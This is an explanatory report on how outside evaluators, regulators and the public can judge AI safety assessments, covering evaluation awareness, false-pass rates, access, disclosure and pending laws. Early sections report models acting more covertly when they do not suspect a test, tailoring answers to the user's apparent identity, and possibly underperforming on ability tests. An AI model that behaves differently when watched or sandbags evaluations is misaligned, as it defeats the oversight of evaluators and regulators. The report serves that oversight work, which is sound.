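A model sometimes writes in its chain of thought that it seems to be in a test, but it may also recognise a test without writing so. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's measurements of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026. The model's written reasoning showed evaluation awareness at a rate of 0.8%, while tools that examined its activations detected unwritten awareness at a rate of 6.5%. An evaluator who could read only the chain of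 thought would have missed most of this awareness. The tools can misread activations, so the 6.5% figure is not exact.

A model that suspects it is being tested sometimes behaves differently. In an experiment, Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, the rate at which it acted covertly rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary test would therefore have made o3 look better behaved than it was when it did not suspect a test. o3 is now an old model, and later ones may respond differently.

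Models may also respond differently depending on who the user appears to be. Krywko describes research by Transluce, which gave models the same tasks but varied the user's apparent identity. The differences were small on average, but models tended to answer people from AI companies more cautiously. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones do not.

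Evaluation awareness raises the false-pass rate of every evaluator whose tests the model can recognise. If three independent evaluators each pass 90% of safe systems and 30% of unsafe ones, three passes take a regulator from even odds to 96% confidence that a system is safe. But if a fifth of unsafe systems recognise every test and behave well, each evaluator passes 44% of unsafe systems instead of 30%, and the chance that all three pass an unsafe system rises from about 3% to 22%. Three passes then justify only 77% confidence.

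A fail loses less of its value as evidence than a pass does, because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test has no reason to fail because of that suspicion. In the same example, a single fail would still be 5.6 times as likely for an unsafe system as for a safe one, down from 7 times. Tests of ability are different because a model might deliberately do badly to hide what it can do. Birch thinks this happened in Ashdown's tests.

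Evaluators could instead examine how a model behaves in ordinary use, where there are fewer signs of a test. Chiodo recommends sampling a model's behaviour when it does not think anyone is looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that such samples do not reveal new problems before they happen. Evaluators probably need both methods, so that they can create rare situations in tests and use samples to check whether the model's good behaviour continues outside the tests.

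### The case for deeper access, and its limits

Apollo Research argues that evaluators can no longer assess the risk of losing control of AI by watching models from outside. It wants developers to give outside evaluators raw chains of thought, activations, versions with fewer safeguards, and the means to train models further. It also wants them to be able to suppress a model's awareness of being tested if the developer can. In general, Apollo thinks outside evaluators should have the same access as the developer's own testers unless the developer can show that they don't need it or that an alternative works as well.

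The o3 experiment supports this well, because nobody could have run it without permission to edit the model's reasoning. Apollo Research evaluates models for a living and would benefit from the access it recommends, but that does not weaken the experiment. A stronger objection is that each additional organisation with access is another possible source of leaks. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believed nobody had accessed sensitive information. Apollo Research suggests that evaluators could do the most sensitive work in isolated environments, but researchers still have to work out the technical details.

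Deeper access would not be enough by itself. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure that outside evaluations produce useful results, now that leading companies have committed to allowing them. Access lets an evaluator look for evidence, but a list of everything the evaluator was allowed to see does not show that the evaluator looked in the right place or understood what it found.

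Suppose a developer gives Ashdown 10,000 documents, one of which records a dangerous incident, and Ashdown has time to read 500. If it picks them at random, it has a 5% chance of finding the record of the incident. An engineer who remembers the incident could direct Ashdown to that document in a minute. Chiodo says that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors primarily need access to people. He also wants audit teams to include an expert for each role on the development team, which would make audits more expensive.

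METR's reviews support both sides of this argument. In 2025 it found the problem with the chain of thought by asking a question, and at OpenAI it corrected a misreading by following up. But in each case it first needed enough access to know what to ask. An evaluator with inside access but only two days may learn little more than a customer would, so more access is worth having if evaluators also get the time and staff to use it.

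### What an evaluator should disclose

Suppose Ashdown writes that it had deep access to a model and found no evidence that it could break into networks. The legislator can't tell whether Ashdown tested the model for an hour or a year, or whether its filters were on. A useful report would also state:

- which version of the model Ashdown tested, with which safeguards, and whether it could see the raw chain of thought and activations
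- how many people worked on it, for how long, with how much computing power, and who paid
- who set the scope, what it excluded, and which requests the developer refused
- which facts Ashdown checked for itself and which it took from the developer
- how it looked for evaluation awareness and how much it found
- what the developer removed or asked it to reword, and which conclusions depend on removed material
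- how many known dangers it caught when it used the same methods and access

METR already discloses much of this. Its November assessment includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Most of these disclosures would not reveal trade secrets, although METR found some redactions hard to describe without giving away what Anthropic had removed. Even then, an evaluator can say which conclusion the redaction affects.

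The last disclosure on the list is the most useful to a novice and probably the hardest to provide. If Ashdown reported that it had caught 14 of 20 dangers another team had planted in similar models, the legislator could estimate its false-pass rate at 30%. Because the test had only 20 cases, the true rate for such dangers could be from about 12% to 54%, and it might be higher for dangers nobody had planted. Even so, the legislator would have a number to start from, which a description of Ashdown's access could not provide.

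## How the public and regulators should use third-party assessments

If Ashdown published a false-pass rate, the legislator would still have to decide whether it was low enough, which depends on how much harm a mistaken pass would do. A one-in-seven rate may be tolerable for a homework app but reckless for a model that could help someone shut down a power grid.

### How much confidence a decision needs

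Suppose that releasing a safe system brings a benefit B, releasing an unsafe one causes a loss L, and holding a system back brings neither. If p is the chance that the system is unsafe, release is worthwhile on average only if (1 − p) × B is greater than p × L. That rearranges to:

p < B ÷ (B + L)

The chance of harm has to be below 10% if the loss would be nine times the benefit, and below 1% if it would be 99 times the benefit.

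A pass from the strict evaluator, with its 10% false-pass rate, raised the regulator's confidence that the system was safe from 80% to 97%. The remaining chance of harm, about 2.6%, is low enough if L is nine times B, but not if it is 99 times B. A pass from the lax evaluator raised the regulator's confidence to only 86%, and the remaining 14% chance of harm is too high in both cases.

Of 1,000 such systems, 800 are safe and 200 unsafe. With L at nine times B, the totals are:

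| What the regulator releases | Safe systems released | Unsafe systems released | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 800 | 200 | −1,000B |
| Whatever the lax evaluator passes | 760 | 120 | −320B |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whatever the strict evaluator passes | 760 | 20 | +580B |

If a regulator would otherwise release every system, using the lax evaluator is better than having no evaluator. But a regulator who can hold systems back does better to ignore the lax evaluator's passes. If L were 99 times B, releasing even the systems that the strict evaluator passes would lead to a net loss of 1,220B.

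The same formula shows how low the false-pass rate must be. With the same starting confidence and an evaluator that passes 95% of safe systems, the rate must be below about 42% if L is nine times B, and below about 3.8% if L is 99 times B. In the second case, a pass from a second strict evaluator would also be enough, because two independent passes would leave only a 0.3% chance of harm. The chance would be higher if the two evaluators shared tests.

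Nobody can put exact figures on B and L for a frontier model. The formula is still useful because it separates two disagreements that people often confuse, one about how likely harm is and the other about how much harm is worth risking for a given benefit. Evaluators may know more than the legislator about the first, but they have no special authority on the second.

A regulator can also reduce the potential loss, L, by limiting the release. After a pass from the lax evaluator, release is worthwhile if L is less than about 6.3 times the benefit. A trial with a few hundred supervised customers might meet that condition even if a worldwide release would not.

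A developer has its own B and L. If it receives the whole benefit of a release but bears only a tenth of a loss 99 times as large, it gains on average from any release with a chance of harm below about 9%, whereas the public would want a chance below 1%. A developer can therefore sincerely believe that a release is worth the risk when everyone else should expect to lose from it.

### What a regulator can do that a citizen cannot

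Someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals needs much less assurance than someone who lets an AI agent into their bank account. But refusing to use a model doesn't protect a person if the model helps someone else attack a hospital. Citizens can influence risks of that kind mainly through politics, and finding out whether anyone makes evaluators do their work properly may be more useful to them than trying to judge the model.

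Citizens can only use the cues available to them, but a regulator with legal powers can make those cues more informative by choosing the auditor, ordering back-checks, demanding records and punishing false reports. Gujarat's reformed audits cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

Penalties have to be large if detection is unlikely. Suppose a false report is worth $100,000 to an auditor in future business. If the regulator rechecks one report in five and recognises half of the false ones it checks, a false report has a 10% chance of being discovered. The penalty has to exceed $1 million to make lying unprofitable. But AI evaluators can make honest mistakes, and a regulator that punished every wrong conclusion would push them to fail every system or write vague reports. It would do better to punish invented tests and concealed results, which it can establish from records.

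Large buyers have some of the same powers because, unlike an individual customer who clicks "accept", they can negotiate their contracts. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a prominent law school that was about to license an AI product when it found a clause forbidding any "test or review" of the system. The school got the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations. American federal agencies must make sure their contracts let them test the AI tools they use in high-stakes settings.

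A regulator can also obtain good evidence and keep it from the public. A June 2026 executive order told officials to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers to submit unreleased models, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). In August, the White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). In a letter published by ARI (2026), an AI policy group, a coalition asked President Trump to release it.

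Secrecy about individual test questions is reasonable, since developers could train models to pass them and attackers could learn from them. Secrecy is harder to justify for the rules on who tests models and what happens when a model fails. Representative Lori Trahan argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (quoted by Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). If citizens cannot see those rules, they have to trust the government just as they would otherwise have to trust the company.

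### Who should choose the assessor

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-appointed auditor | The developer | It can start quickly | Lenient firms win more work |
| Publicly appointed private auditor | A regulator, by lot or by expertise | An auditor can offend a developer and still get work | The regulator has to know which firms are competent |
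| Government evaluator | The law assigns the job to a public body | It needs no fee from the developer and can handle secrets | It needs many specialists and may face political pressure |
| Certification | Usually the developer, from a list of approved certifiers | Buyers can recognise a simple mark | One mark has to serve people with very different stakes |

The White House accord uses the first arrangement. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They have until 31 January to put in place minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls, so an auditor hired on time may have to wait a month for the standards it is supposed to check. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors' work has no deadline.

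A committee of each company's board will evaluate the auditors' reports, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). That could help directors who want to know about problems. But the five dated commitments that Stan lists include announcing a roadmap for safety controls, not publishing the auditors' findings. A citizen may therefore learn that a company hired an auditor but not what the auditor found. Hiring an auditor is very weak evidence of safety, because a company with an unsafe model could do the same.

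*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, most of them American, to see when governments do the auditing themselves. In aviation, public bodies take a large part in designing audits, collecting evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors. Public bodies tended to do more where information was sensitive, checking was costly, the risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm.

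Frontier AI has all four features. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that governments be directly involved in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms under public oversight could check a company's management and security, and run tests that need only the model's answers. The comparison shows which arrangements governments usually use under which conditions. Stein and colleagues did not measure how well each one worked, so the usual arrangement may not be the best one.

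A division of labour like this would still require a lot of public staff, perhaps hundreds in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU. It would also expose evaluators to politics. On the day he signed the accord, Trump promised never to stifle the technology's growth. A government evaluator whose superiors want rapid growth may face pressure to pass models, even though developers don't pay the evaluator. Private auditors appointed by a regulator would be further from that pressure, but the regulator would still face it.

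Certification would reduce a long assessment to a mark that buyers could recognise. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI market to a used-car market in which buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones. Buyers discount every seller's claims equally, so a seller earns nothing extra for being careful. In a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners cited in the paper, 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Investors like these would probably welcome a reliable mark.

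A certification mark can't be more reliable than the assessment behind it. It also looks the same to every buyer, even though buyers differ in how much risk they can accept. If a certified system has a 2.6% chance of being unsafe, a company that would lose nine times as much from an unsafe system as it would gain from a safe one can reasonably use it, but a power grid operator that would lose 99 times as much should not. Graded certificates, like the assurance levels in the frontier AI auditing proposal, would help.

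Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certificates to depend on what happens when people use a system, as well as on tests before release. For example, a hospital could count the errors a system makes when writing up doctors' notes and compare them with the certifier's claims. But evidence from use would come too late for catastrophic risks.

### What Europe learned from auditing platforms

The EU already requires audits of some complicated software. Under its Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services create, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections. They must also pay for an independent audit at least once a year.

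The platform picks its own auditor, under rules that resemble the ones that failed in Gujarat. The auditor can't have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months, its fee can't depend on the result, and it can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, warned before the first audit reports appeared that traditional audit firms might weaken the law. They feared that standard procedures, subcontracting and tight deadlines would crowd out ambitious methods from research. The big accountancy firms wrote most of the first reports, which came out in late 2024. This supports the prediction about who would get the work, but someone would have to repeat a sample of the audits to test whether they were bad.

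Two other parts of the law would be useful for AI. A platform that gets anything less than a fully positive audit has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or justify doing something else, and it must later publish both the audit and its response. This is close to the duty to answer that AI developers lack. The law also lets approved researchers request a platform's data to study the same kinds of risk. As Terzis and colleagues note, these researchers also provide outside oversight, and their work could expose a careless audit.

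### What the law required at the end of 2026

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks, but does not require them to hire outside evaluators. Developers that sign the accompanying code of practice, published in July 2025, promise to use qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody suitable. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

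California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. LawAI, a legal research institute, classifies both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as transparency and incident-reporting laws. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois passed its own frontier-model safety bill in 2026.

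No federal law required outside assessment, though members of Congress had proposed several that would. A draft bill from June would have made developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue hire a licensed "independent verification organization" (Cybersecurity Dive), which would have audited whether they met the bill's transparency requirements. A clean audit would therefore have shown that a company had made the required disclosures, but not that its model was safe.

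The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, proposed independent audits and uniform national standards meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By December Trahan had revised it, and two stricter bills were competing with it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford point out in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that none of the three would override stronger state laws.

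| Rule or proposal | Status | Who would assess a model | Government power over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Act in force, code voluntary | The developer, plus outside evaluators if it signed the code | Can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California SB 53 | In force | The developer, which discloses any outside help | None |
| White House accord | Voluntary | An auditor the company hires | None |
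| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Bill | Independent verification organisations | Can block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Independent verification organisations | Has to approve each advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Can block dangerous models |

The SAFE AI Act would change the most cues. Its evaluators would work for the government and test models before internal use and before release. Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties, which would bring a company's L closer to everyone else's. But Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, and that it had only one Republican backer.

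The two bills that rely on verification organisations could work well or badly, depending on who chooses the organisation for each assessment. Licensing would keep out unqualified firms, but if developers could still choose among the licensed ones and nobody repeated a sample of the tests, lenient firms would have the same advantage they had in Gujarat.

### Whom people trust

Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 59% of the American public and 55% of the AI experts surveyed had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The similar figures count against the idea that people distrust AI companies only because they do not understand the technology.

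Trust is also linked to which rules people want. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who trusted the government more were more likely to support regulating AI, while those who trusted AI companies more were less likely to support restrictions. The survey cannot establish which attitude causes the other. But if trust in companies reduces the demand for outside checks, misplaced trust could last longer, because fewer people would be looking for evidence against it.

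*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) found that, among almost 41,000 people in 24 countries, optimism about science and technology in general was the best predictor of whether someone thought AI was good for humanity. It also distinguishes trust in technology companies, regulators, scientific experts and news organisations, since a person may trust one and not another. Some people may even favour AI because they distrust the human institutions it might replace.

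None of these surveys shows which sources deserve trust. Suppose 70% of the public trust an evaluator. If it began passing 60% of the systems it should fail, up from 10%, most of those people would not know, and the 70% would hardly change. Its popularity would therefore be almost no evidence of whether it was strict or lax (the likelihood ratio would be close to 1).

Surveys are still useful for finding where public trust in evaluators differs from their reliability. Flanders and Nungsari cite Busuioc and Maggetti, who argue that governments should aim for trust that matches an institution's demonstrated trustworthiness, rather than simply trying to maximise trust. If back-checks showed that a popular evaluator was careless, the regulator would have to lower the public's trust in it. A campaign to raise trust in AI evaluation generally would make that harder.

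### Questions for the reader of a safety assessment

The following questions are ordered so that a bad answer to an early one can make the rest unnecessary. The example is METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's efforts.

1. What does the report conclude, and about which system? METR agreed that there was a low risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 acting on their own in ways that contributed significantly to a catastrophe. That does not cover people who misuse the models, or the more capable models that Anthropic has released since.
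2. What decision depends on it, and how bad would a mistake be? Both models were already on sale, so the review could bear on whether to withdraw them but not on whether to release them. The possible loss was very large, and a regulator can't compare the word "low" with B ÷ (B + L) without putting a number on it.
3. Who gave the evaluator the work, and what could it lose? METR accepts no funding from AI companies. But it needed Anthropic's cooperation for this review and would need it again for later ones.
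4. What did the evaluator see for itself, and what did it take on trust? METR read the unredacted report but had to take Anthropic's estimates of computing power on trust.
5. Would the evaluator have noticed if the conclusion was wrong? METR's questions led Anthropic to correct one mistake, but they might not have exposed a deliberate deception, and nobody has measured METR's false-pass rate for reviews like this.
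6. What did the developer remove from the public version? The redactions were small and marked, and METR judged them reasonable.
7. Has anyone else checked the conclusion in a different way? A team inside Anthropic reviewed the report too, but it worked for the developer. An outsider should count METR's agreement as one independent opinion.
8. Who has to respond, and when does the conclusion expire? Anthropic revised parts of its report, though METR had no power to make it do so. The conclusion also lost much of its practical value once newer models replaced the two that METR had considered.

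A citizen who worked through these answers in 2025 would have had fair grounds to believe that Anthropic's case for those two models contained no obvious blunder, but not to treat the review as a guarantee or apply its findings to the next model.

A regulator with the same document could have required Anthropic to repeat under oath the answers that METR was unable to publish, with a penalty for false ones. It could also have chosen a second evaluator to check a few of those answers against the company's records.
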